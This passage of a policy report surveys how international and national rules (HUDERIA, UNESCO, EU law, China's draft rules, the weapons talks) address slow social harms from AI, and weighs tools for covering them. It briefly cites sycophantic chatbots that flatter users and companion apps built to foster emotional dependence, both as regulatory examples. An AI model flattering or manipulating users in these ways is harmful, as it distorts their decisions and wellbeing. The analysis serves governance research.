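4. **Mitigation plan.** The team looks first for ways to avoid each harm, then for ways to reduce it, and only then for ways to repair or compensate for it. The office could remove nationality from the data, make officials write down their own reasons, and suspend payments only after a hearing.

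The team repeats the assessment when the program or its use changes. HUDERIA rates the number of people affected as well as the seriousness of the harm, so it can detect a widespread, moderate harm that a company's threshold for a single disaster would miss. The ratings still depend on judgement. A team can count claimants who lost money, but it has no comparable figure for damage to the rule of law.

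HUDERIA also assesses one system at a time. If 300 towns each adopted a scoring program, each town could correctly judge its own effect on public administration to be small, and the country could still lose many of the officials who know how to assess a claim. Someone would need to assess the 300 programs together, just as with the harm from ten companies' chatbots.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and the Global Digital Compact

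The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence covers more of the eight harms. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. According to the Recommendation, people interacting with AI "should never be objectified". States should make sure that users can easily tell whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine, and can refuse the machine and ask for a human. States should also make people aware that they attribute human qualities to machines, particularly where children are involved.

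The Recommendation also covers work and culture. Under it, states should assess AI's impact on labour markets and act on what they find. UNESCO also encourages them to examine how translation tools and voice assistants affect language, including the risk that endangered languages and local dialects disappear. The Recommendation is one of the few official texts that explain how AI could make cultures more alike.

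A UNESCO recommendation is not binding, but member states are expected to report on how they apply it. On the coverage scale, "states should" counts as a duty if the task is specific enough for others to check, as it did for the Hiroshima code, even though it is weaker than "states shall". "States are encouraged to" does not count as a duty. If a government ran a social scoring system, which the Recommendation opposes, UNESCO could criticise it and other states could complain, but nobody could impose a penalty.

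UNESCO has published two tools that the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes as complements to the Recommendation. One assesses how ready a country is to govern AI, and the other assesses the ethical impact of a particular system. The first could reveal, for example, that a ministry has bought AI systems but has no one who can audit them. That makes it more useful for detecting institutional erosion than a test of any single model, though it measures how prepared a country is rather than the damage done.

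The Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, covers digital technology in general. In it, governments recognised that this technology can be used to manipulate information in ways that harm societies. They promised to protect the integrity of democratic processes and to introduce teaching on digital and media literacy by 2030. This duty to respond to degraded public information falls mainly on schools, not on the companies whose systems produce the material. A country without such teaching in 2030 would have broken its promise, and the General Assembly could raise this in its reviews of the compact. The compact's main practical results for AI so far have been the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

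### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. The ban on manipulation applies only if four conditions are met:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
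- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

It's enough for the techniques to have this effect, even if the company intended no harm. But the rule would still be hard to apply to a sycophantic chatbot. Suppose a chatbot persuades a user that a friend is entirely to blame for a quarrel, and the user ends the friendship. Cheng and colleagues' experiments make the third condition plausible, since flattered participants were less willing to make amends. A regulator would find the first and fourth harder to prove, because a chatbot that agrees too readily may not be using a "purposefully manipulative" technique, and one lost friendship may not count as significant harm.

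In non-binding guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission describes a clearer breach, in which a companion app imitates human emotions in ways that make users emotionally dependent on it, which could lead to serious harm such as suicidal behaviour. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can be significant and build up over time. The act also refers to harm to "groups of persons", so a regulator could try to add up small harms across many users, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept that argument.

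National authorities enforce the ban. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The same part of the act bans some forms of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour or character and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. This is the EU rule that most closely addresses the reduction of people to data points. The act also sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, welfare and courts, but these duties did not yet apply in late 2026. One of them is that the people overseeing such a system must be able to recognise automation bias.

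### The code of practice on general-purpose models

The ban applies to particular uses of AI. A separate part of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, in the EU's sense of the term. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply and lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

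The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The drafters were particularly concerned about long conversations in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence. A developer first works out how its model could contribute to such manipulation and tests it for the relevant abilities. It then estimates the risk, decides whether the risk is acceptable, adds safeguards if necessary, and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office. After release, it keeps looking for evidence that the estimate was wrong.

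This puts manipulation at "measured" on the scale, though neither the definition nor Google DeepMind's threshold clearly covers people who gradually hand over their decisions to a helpful model. The code calls for measurable risk tiers for each of the four listed risks, but OpenAI's governance framework has none for manipulation. The AI Office may therefore have to decide whether an "exploratory" approach is enough.

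Developers must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, as the EU defines the term. The code's examples include risks to public mental health, non-discrimination and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. Developers have more freedom with these risks, because they can conclude that one isn't systemic in their case and assess it no further.

A developer that released a highly persuasive model without assessing it for manipulation would probably breach the act. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show by other means that they comply with the act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

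### Digital Services Act: the TikTok Lite case

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 places a similar duty on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must do a risk assessment every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks their services pose. These risks include negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" and serious consequences for people's "physical and mental well-being". Like the AI Act, the Digital Services Act uses the term "systemic risks", but the two categories are separate. Platforms and search engines must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit.

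TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain in spring 2024. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards such as gift vouchers. On 22 April the Commission opened a formal investigation because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addictive behaviour beforehand, particularly among children. TikTok suspended the rewards program two days later. In August it promised to withdraw the program from the EU permanently and not to introduce another that would get around the promise, and the Commission made these promises legally binding.

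The Commission could act because the assessment seemed to be missing, without having to prove that anyone had become addicted. This makes this kind of duty useful against slow harms that would take years to prove. However, the Commission closed the case without fining TikTok or ruling that it had broken the law. The remedy was also unusually simple, since the company only had to remove one optional feature in two countries.

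Risks to elections are harder to address. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election, the European Commission began investigating whether TikTok had managed these risks properly. It had still not reached a decision a year later. Investigators must examine TikTok's recommendation system, political advertising and the behaviour of many accounts, and switching off a single feature is unlikely to solve the problem.

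A platform would breach the act if it skipped an assessment or failed to address a serious risk to public debate. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The rules cover a chatbot only if it operates as, or within, a platform or search engine of that size, so a popular companion app could fall outside them.

### China's rules on human-like services

China has gone further on emotional dependence. Its rules on human-like AI interaction services, in effect since 15 July 2026, cover AI that simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft for comment in December 2025 that sets out its approach in detail. The final duties may be looser than those in the draft, as happened with the country's 2023 rules on generative AI.

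Under the draft, a company may not design a service with the aim of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or making them addicted. It must also:

- assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service, and intervene if it finds extreme emotions or addiction
- remind users that they are talking to an AI, and do so again if they seem to be becoming too dependent
- suggest a break after two hours of continuous use
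- let users of companionship services leave easily, without the service trying to keep them
- have a person take over the conversation if a user talks clearly of suicide

The draft also bans emotional manipulation that damages users' dignity or mental health, and "emotional traps" that lead them into unreasonable decisions. Its rules on dependence address growing dependence itself and, unlike the EU's ban, do not require proof that a user made a particular harmful decision.

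Some of these measures may achieve little. For example, few if any participants in Fang and colleagues' trial would have used ChatGPT long enough to see a reminder after two hours. The duty to assess dependence could help more, but it involves monitoring intimate conversations. The draft requires companies to protect privacy while doing so. However, the draft also bans content that endangers national security, a category that Chinese authorities interpret broadly, and a system that tracks users' moods could also reveal their political views. An international agreement that copied this duty would need much stronger limits on who can see the results.

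A companion app that begged lonely users not to log off would breach the draft. Regulators could order the company to fix the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Users have less power to act, and those who depend on the service may not want to.

### Dignity in the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The harm these weapons do is physical, but some opponents object to them on the grounds of dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that whoever decides to kill should be able to recognise the value of the life at stake and take responsibility for ending it, which a machine cannot do. The machine compares a person with a target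 profile, so that person dies without anyone having considered whether they should.

The objection would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier. It resembles the complaint of someone whose claim a program rejects without a hearing, except that the target can never appeal.

Critics reply that war already kills people whom nobody considers individually. An artillery crew may never see its victims, and a landmine explodes no matter who steps on it. If autonomous weapons hit fewer civilians, the critics say, banning them for the sake of dignity would lead to more deaths. The landmine example is weaker than it seems, because more than 160 countries joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although they did so mainly because mines kill and injure civilians.

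No treaty on autonomous weapons existed in late 2026. The UN's group of government experts had been working on elements of a possible agreement and was due to report them to a review conference on 16–20 November. The experts could not start treaty negotiations themselves, and the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block negotiations. More than 150 countries supported a 2025 General Assembly resolution urging progress towards negotiations, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

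If an army sent out a drone that chose and killed people by itself, existing humanitarian law would still apply. Prosecutors could pursue a commander for a war crime such as deliberately attacking civilians. But if the drone killed only enemy soldiers and the attack was otherwise lawful, there would be no specific international rule under which to punish anyone for delegating the decision to kill. The Council of Europe's convention would not apply, because it excludes defence. UNESCO's Recommendation says that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI, but it isn't binding.

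### Coverage in treaties and laws

Each entry gives the highest level a harm reaches in the text, even if the text is not in force. The EU column combines the AI Act, the code of practice and the Digital Services Act. The Chinese column refers to the December 2025 draft. The table omits the Global Digital Compact because most of it concerns other digital issues, and the weapons talks because they have not produced an agreed text.

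| Harm | Council of Europe convention, 2024 | UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | EU law | China's draft rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising treatment | Tied to a duty | Tied to a duty (access to a human) | Enforced (social scoring) | Enforced (emotional manipulation of users) |
| Loss of autonomy | Tied to a duty | Tied to a duty (right to refuse a machine) | Enforced (mainly through manipulation) | Enforced (dependence) |
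| Manipulation and degraded public information | Tied to a duty | Tied to a duty (media literacy) | Enforced | Enforced |
| Institutional erosion | Tied to a duty | Named as a risk | Enforced (elections and civic discourse) | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Tied to a duty (separation of state powers only) | Named as a risk (market dominance) | Tied to a duty (code of practice) | Absent |
| Discrimination | Tied to a duty | Tied to a duty (impact assessment) | Enforced | Absent |
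| Loss of work and its social role | Named as a risk (in the preamble) | Tied to a duty (labour market studies) | Invoked as a value | Absent |
| Cultural homogenisation | Absent | Named as a risk | Invoked as a value | Absent |

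## Whether slow social harms belong in safety agreements

Human rights treaties and EU law already protect dignity, autonomy and democratic institutions, so a diplomat drafting a safety agreement might reasonably leave them out. But how "safety" is defined has practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the boundaries of a research field help decide who counts as an expert and whose concerns governments hear. Some people think safety agreements should cover only catastrophes. Others would add psychological harm, or would start with the harms AI already causes. Still others think slow harm to society is also a catastrophe.

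### Keeping safety narrow

After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched "safety" from threats to life and limb to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti makes a fuller case in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024). He compares AI safety with the work of the US agency that protects employees from physical injury, and argues that no single body could do that work and also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He also fears that disputes over the ethnic mix of AI-generated pictures would make work on biological weapons a partisan issue.

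A related argument is that governments that distrust each other can still fear the same weapon, but each topic added to an agreement gives one of them a reason to refuse it. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests despite disagreeing about much else.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the narrow definition and count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research. They would judge each project on its merits. Under a narrow definition, a weak project on a remote disaster could win funding over an effective project to reduce discrimination.

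Rivals have also signed broad texts. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, signed by 35 states including the United States and the Soviet Union, covered borders, trade and human rights. It was not binding, and the Soviet government jailed many of the citizens who tried to monitor compliance, but those citizens could cite a promise their government had signed. The two superpowers negotiated limits on nuclear missiles separately. This suggests that a broad text can work as a declaration, but that rivals agree more easily on binding limits when they negotiate one subject at a time.

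The original meaning of "safety" gives little support to those who want a narrow definition. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from the engineering definition, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. By that standard, human extinction caused by a future AI is as recent an addition as systemic injustice. Governments also didn't agree on the meaning. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) quotes Kamala Harris's speech during the Bletchley summit, in which she included threats to "our institutions" among the risks governments must address.

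Albergotti's comparison works because the United States has a separate commission for workplace discrimination. The closest international equivalent for slow AI harms is the Council of Europe's convention, which is not yet in force. If it were, the case for a narrow safety agreement would be stronger.

Events since 2024 partly support his political prediction. When the British and American governments recast safety as security in early 2025, experts told Axios (*Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, 2025) that a narrow approach might leave out ethical concerns such as bias. The US institute's mandate had ranged from nuclear weapons to workforce skills. The institute survived with a narrower mandate, though a new president might have narrowed it anyway. A narrow focus does not guarantee survival either, since the New Delhi declaration left out both catastrophic and social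 risks.

### Adding psychological harm only

Fearnley and colleagues at the University of York share some of these worries but would still extend safety to psychological harm. Safety engineers identify a risk, analyse its likelihood and severity, and judge whether it is acceptable. The York group argues that all three steps are hard to apply to systemic harm, because it develops slowly, depends on politics, culture and the economy, and can be predicted only with speculative assumptions. Psychological harm is more manageable, since psychologists already have tests for distress and health services collect data on it.

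The group illustrates the idea with a bow-tie diagram, a tool for mapping the causes and consequences of an accident:

1. The engineer writes an undesired event in the middle, in this case a chatbot producing toxic content. Google's Gemini did this when it told a user who had asked about American households to "please die".
2. Causes go on the left, such as developers failing to monitor the system.
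3. Between the causes and the event go controls that might prevent it, such as having testers try to provoke bad answers.
4. Consequences go on the right, in this case minor or major psychological harm.
5. Between the event and its consequences go controls that limit the damage, such as a cap on how much someone can use the chatbot.

The same exercise shows the group's difficulty when applied to a declining court system, because there is no single event to put in the middle. An engineer could choose a smaller event, such as a judge signing a ruling that nobody has checked, and easily think of ways to prevent it. But nobody knows how many unchecked rulings it takes before a court stops doing its job, which the right-hand side would have to show.

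The York group cites social media regulation as its precedent. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and in 2024 Australia passed a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The group admits that the analogy between social media and AI is imperfect, but both operate worldwide and shape what people read and see. However, the EU's Digital Services Act covers elections and public debate as well as mental health, so the precedent does not clearly support stopping at psychological harm.

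Pollution is another awkward case for the York proposal. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a 2024 San Francisco meeting on openness and AI safety, mentions the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. Nobody can trace one child's asthma to one car, yet regulators limit what each car may emit. Fearnley and colleagues themselves note that safety engineers already include environmental damage in their work. They could reply that emission limits rest on decades of research linking particular pollutants to disease, and that no such research exists for machine-written rulings.

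They assign systemic harm to "ethical AI", a broader category that includes safe AI, without dismissing it as unimportant. In a company, this division could leave systemic harm to a department with less power to delay a release.

Their low threshold for psychological harm could make the term "safety" too broad if even passing frustration counts. Fearnley and Habli, two members of the same group, describe a similar change in "bullying," which once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child and later came to include milder and unintentional acts. A risk assessment could still dismiss trivial cases.

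### Starting with present harms

Twelve civil society participants at Bletchley signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). They pointed to a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy, competition and false information. They argued that without the laws and institutions needed to handle today's dangers, governments would be unprepared for any worse ones that might come. They wanted governments to enforce existing law first, then require independent testing, let people seek redress and give regulators power to impose penalties. They also wanted evaluators to study AI where people use it and to ask whether a task needs AI. A laboratory test of the Dutch benefits model would not have revealed that officials could not explain its scores to parents.

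The next day Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, told government leaders and AI executives that a few companies were gaining too much influence over the economy and politics. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she argued that the race to build larger models increases demand for chips, cloud computing and data that only a few companies control. She also asked, "safety for whom?" That July, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson had similarly argued in *Science* that making advanced AI safe includes reducing its risks to human rights, social justice and democracy.

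Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, adds that the label itself can do harm. If a program rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to race and gives no explanation, the applicant cannot prove this, and the employer can keep calling the program safe. Deepak P. also complains that official safety texts contain praise for democracy and rights but no visible plan for protecting them. On the scale used here, those texts reach only "invoked as a value".

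A critic could accept all of this and still doubt that a summit is the right place to act. A country can reform its own benefits office alone, but it needs other countries' help against a pathogen released abroad. The British organisers reasoned this way when they left bias and misinformation mainly to national governments and existing international bodies. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, hoped the next summit would settle which standards must be international and which could be left to each country. He also insisted that attention to frontier risks must not detract from work on harm to vulnerable people.

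Kak's concern about concentration of power passes this test. A small country has little control over foreign cloud providers, so the problem is international even if it causes no deaths. The test is a weaker reason to exclude discrimination, because the same few models serve users in many countries.

Putting present harms first might not help with the slowest ones, though. The decade of evidence is mostly about harm to identifiable people. There is much less evidence that AI weakens courts or whole populations' judgement, so a government that started with the best-documented harms might take years to reach these slower ones. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take both current and long-term risks seriously without ranking them strictly. They want the debate to be about accountability instead of superintelligence.

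### Treating slow erosion as a catastrophe

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues for a modest version of this position, in which the social and political effects of existing AI can make other existential risks more likely or harder to manage. For example, a government whose citizens don't believe its health ministry will struggle to contain an engineered virus. There is some evidence for this link outside AI. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found lower Covid infection rates where people trusted their government and one another more, although this correlation doesn't prove that trust was the cause.

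Kasirzadeh goes further, arguing that accumulated damage to institutions could itself end in irreversible disaster. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's gradual loss of influence over institutions could do the same.

Many specialists worry about these harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer a survey over several rounds and see one another's views. The 272 experts each chose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (tied at 21.6%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity, so experts seem more willing to call concentrated power a catastrophe than the loss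 of skills.

If every slow trend that could conceivably end in disaster counts as catastrophic, the term will no longer help governments set priorities. One solution might be to count only harms that also damage a society's means of correcting them. A country can retrain workers after mass job losses if its elections and courts still function. If those fail, it may be unable to correct other harms. This test would include institutional erosion and concentration of power but probably exclude cultural homogenisation. Someone would still have to judge how close an institution is to losing its ability to recover.

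### Whether a harm must be measurable

The York group's objection concerns what engineers can assess, but governments have often negotiated about things they could not measure. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system for checking compliance, yet more than 180 states have joined it. The risk of having no such system is that states can cheat, as the Soviet Union did by running a huge secret weapons programme after it joined. Climate negotiators first promised, in 1992, to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without saying how much was dangerous. Five years later, they gave rich countries targets for emissions, which inspectors could count.

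Measurement seems to matter less for including a harm in an agreement than for getting parties to comply. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence protects the "effectiveness" of democratic institutions without defining a unit for measuring it.

Catastrophic risks are also measured indirectly. When a company tests whether its model could help build a biological weapon, it measures the model's abilities as a proxy for harm, not the number of people who would die. Researchers could also use proxies for slow harms, such as the share of a court's rulings that a judge has read in full. The weapons test is more convincing because people already understand how a pathogen kills, whereas how unread rulings would cause a court to fail is largely guesswork.

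### Whether one risk takes attention from another

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* gives a reason for worrying about such narratives. People and institutions have finite attention and tend to look where others are looking.

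The claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms depends on several assumptions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether each supposed effect happens, whether such talk causes it, and whether it diverts anyone's attention. Critics say, for instance, that such talk feeds investment and hype. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and that investment made people more worried about existential risk.

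The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, participants saw five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about AI's benefits, or none. Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

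One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

Participants could rate every risk highly, but negotiators with two days and a few pages have to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

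Governments' record gives mixed evidence that catastrophic risks crowd out social harms. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one with society. But two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as weapons. If catastrophic risks were crowding out social harms, the latter should have gained space whenever the former disappeared. They gained a little in Paris, but in New Delhi both were missing. Competition for space is clearest within a single document, such as the 2026 safety report, which dropped bias to concentrate on frontier AI. Even so, a UN panel took up bias a few months later.

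### Two research fields that rarely meet

Some of the dispute is between the AI safety and AI ethics communities, whose members often suspect each other's motives. Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti he suspected that people who work on bias were broadening the word "safety" to end efforts to prevent human extinction. Some critics on the ethics side think talk of extinction serves the big technology companies.

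*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. It classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 set the two agendas side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field.

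These figures are approximate. The researchers' own scores at first agreed only loosely with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their judgements. "Disengaged" also doesn't mean hostile, since someone writing about errors in speech recognition has no particular reason to discuss biological weapons.

About three-quarters of the papers that engaged with the other field, from either side, dealt with what evidence a claim of safety needs, so they had more in common than the quarrel suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a joint account of what tests can establish as the largest opportunity for cooperation. Such an account would also help with slow harms, since the York group's main difficulty is measuring them.

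Another opportunity is research on many AI systems together, since systems that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. The researchers found only six papers between the fields that addressed this. The ten chatbots that cause great harm without crossing any company's threshold pose a closely related problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not expect every disagreement to disappear. They also do not claim that cooperation is always best, since an outright attack can expose assumptions that would go unchallenged in a polite joint paper.

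Some people concerned with extreme risks already work with people concerned with social harms. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that focuses on extreme risks, signed the Bletchley communiqué alongside the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

### What counts as a healthy institution

A clause on institutional erosion needs a shared definition of a healthy institution, and governments disagree about that more than about what a nerve agent does. A liberal democracy would expect a healthy court to rule against the government when the law requires it, while an authoritarian government might see the same ruling as a sign that the court is failing.

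Governments have agreed on narrower points. About 190 parties, including China, Russia and the United States, have joined the UN Convention against Corruption, which requires them to take measures to strengthen judges' integrity. In 2015 all UN member states adopted the goal of "effective, accountable and transparent institutions". One indicator of progress is how satisfied people were with their last experience of public services.

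These texts show that rivals can agree that judges should not take bribes and that offices should answer letters. They might also agree that a tax official must be able to explain a decision. But a court could meet all these standards in ordinary disputes and still obey the government in political cases. An agreement between rivals could therefore detect a loss of competence without detecting a loss of independence. It would still be worth having, but a government could cite good results under it to defend its courts against criticism.

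A smaller group of governments could ask for more, as the leaders at Seoul did when they mentioned the rule of law. But such a group would leave out some of the governments most likely to use AI against their own institutions.

### Whether such clauses would license censorship

Albergotti reports that one attendee at a White House advisory committee meeting disliked putting content moderation in the same category as biological weapons. The attendee worried that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI". Vice President Vance's speech in Paris a year later suggests the worry was justified.

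A more serious danger than a bad reputation is that a government can use an international promise to fight disinformation as cover for punishing critics. Since March 2022, people in Russia have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the armed forces. Russia didn't need a treaty to pass that law, but a treaty could make future laws like it look respectable.

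Limiting safety to psychological harm does not remove the problem. Fearnley and colleagues cite a new offence in Britain's Online Safety Act of knowingly sending a false message, without a reasonable excuse, with the intent to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm". The conditions are fairly strict, since a prosecutor has to prove intent. An earlier version of the bill would have gone further by making the largest platforms address some content that was legal but harmful to adults. The government removed that duty in November 2022, after critics warned that platforms would delete lawful speech as a precaution.

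The objection is strongest against clauses that require someone to decide what is true, and "information integrity" in the Paris statement is vague enough to be read that way. It is weaker against a rule that a chatbot must identify itself as a machine, though even this restricts a developer's freedom a little. Several of the eight harms have little to do with speech. Requiring a human official to answer for benefit decisions doesn't restrict what anyone may say, and a similar requirement for content removals would help people whose posts a government had ordered a platform to delete.

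## How agreements could cover these harms

Governments can act on slow social harms without first agreeing on what "safety" means. The table lists nine tools, roughly from the least ambitious to the most. The last column gives the highest coverage level each tool could reach if national law backs it where necessary.

| Tool | Who would act | Harms it suits best | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
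| Naming the harm | Governments drafting a declaration | All eight | Named as a risk |
| Sharing usage data | AI developers | Loss of autonomy; manipulation; loss of work | Tied to a duty |
| Common indicators | Statistical offices and testing institutes | Institutional erosion; loss of autonomy; concentration of power; cultural homogenisation | Measured |
| Reports of cumulative harm | Developers, public bodies and complaint services | Manipulation; discrimination; loss of autonomy | Enforced |
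| Impact assessment before adoption | Public bodies | Dehumanising treatment; discrimination; institutional erosion | Enforced |
| Triggers based on trends | Public bodies, developers and regulators | Institutional erosion; discrimination; loss of autonomy | Enforced |
| Right to a human decision | Public bodies and courts | Dehumanising treatment; discrimination | Enforced |
| Tax on AI use | Tax authorities | Loss of work | Enforced |
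| Framework treaty with later protocols | States | Any harm that a protocol covers | Enforced |

### Naming the harm

Switzerland could propose a sentence like this for the 2027 Geneva declaration: "AI can leave courts, schools and public offices less able to do their work, even where nobody intends it." This is an invented example, and no summit text yet contains anything like it. Governments that disagree about democracy might still accept it, because it accuses no government and nobody would have to decide what is true to apply it.

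Negotiators would have to spend some time on such a sentence and perhaps make a concession on another clause. It would not oblige anyone to do anything, but campaigners could quote it to their own governments, and the drafters of later texts could build on it.

In November 2025 an expert group at the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, proposed that governments agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, modelled on the international scale for nuclear accidents. Its report lists market concentration, dependence on technology, opaque decisions in public services and the erosion of social trust among these risks. The nuclear scale rates events, so an AI scale would need a different design to cover gradual harms, such as a court system that deteriorates over ten years.

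Vague terms are the main danger at this stage, because a government could call a newspaper's report on government corruption a threat to "social trust". Defining a harm by what an office can no longer do is safer than defining it by what people should believe.

### Sharing usage data

Much of the evidence on how chatbots affect people is in companies' records. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "detection asymmetry". Developers can see what happens in conversations but have little incentive to report it, while the people who could assess the harm can't see the conversations.

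The New Delhi pledge on usage data covers only AI's economic effects. A broader pledge could add how often users hand over personal decisions to AI, how much time the heaviest users spend with companion chatbots, and how many public offices use a product to draft rulings. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026) describes a more modest proposal by Sara Hooker, co-founder of Adaption Labs, that would require developers to state which languages their models cover and what they have not tested.

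The largest developers already analyse these records, so the extra work would be small. Privacy is a bigger concern, as it is under China's draft rules on companion chatbots. To protect it, companies could publish only totals for large groups, but outside researchers would then find it harder to check the figures.

Companies that choose their own categories can choose ones that make them look good. OpenAI counts users who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic counts conversations that could disempower the user. Gomez and colleagues point out that these categories overlap but don't match, so nobody can add up the figures or use them to tell which product does more harm.

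### Common indicators

Governments could solve that problem by agreeing on what to count. At the New Delhi summit the computer scientist Wendy Hall called for systematic measurement of AI's effects on society, according to Digital Watch. She compared the task to the work of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's standards of measurement. The international network of testing institutes could coordinate the work with national statistical offices. Possible indicators include:

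- the share of benefit decisions that an official reviewed
- how well people solve unfamiliar problems without AI after a year of using it
- how many of a ministry's essential systems depend on one supplier
- how similar pupils' essays on the same topic are to one another, compared with essays from before 2022

The last two would give governments some information on concentration of power and cultural homogenisation, which most of the other tools hardly cover. All four would need repeated data collection in many countries. Governments will pay for comparable data even when the results may embarrass them, as the OECD's PISA tests show. About 80 countries and economies took part in 2022 to compare 15-year-olds' skills.

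People judged by an indicator often find ways to improve it without improving the service. England once required hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident it could meet the target. A benefits office could likewise meet a target for human review by having officials click "approve" every ten seconds. Inspectors would have to check a random sample of decisions as well as the totals.

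### Incident reports that accept cumulative harm

The number of AI incidents recorded worldwide rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference report, which uses data from the OECD. But slow harms rarely enter such records. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. The harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes could be missed at nearly every step, because no single applicant has the means to pursue the case and no journalist hears of it.

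*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, probably undercounts growing dependence on chatbots for the same reason.

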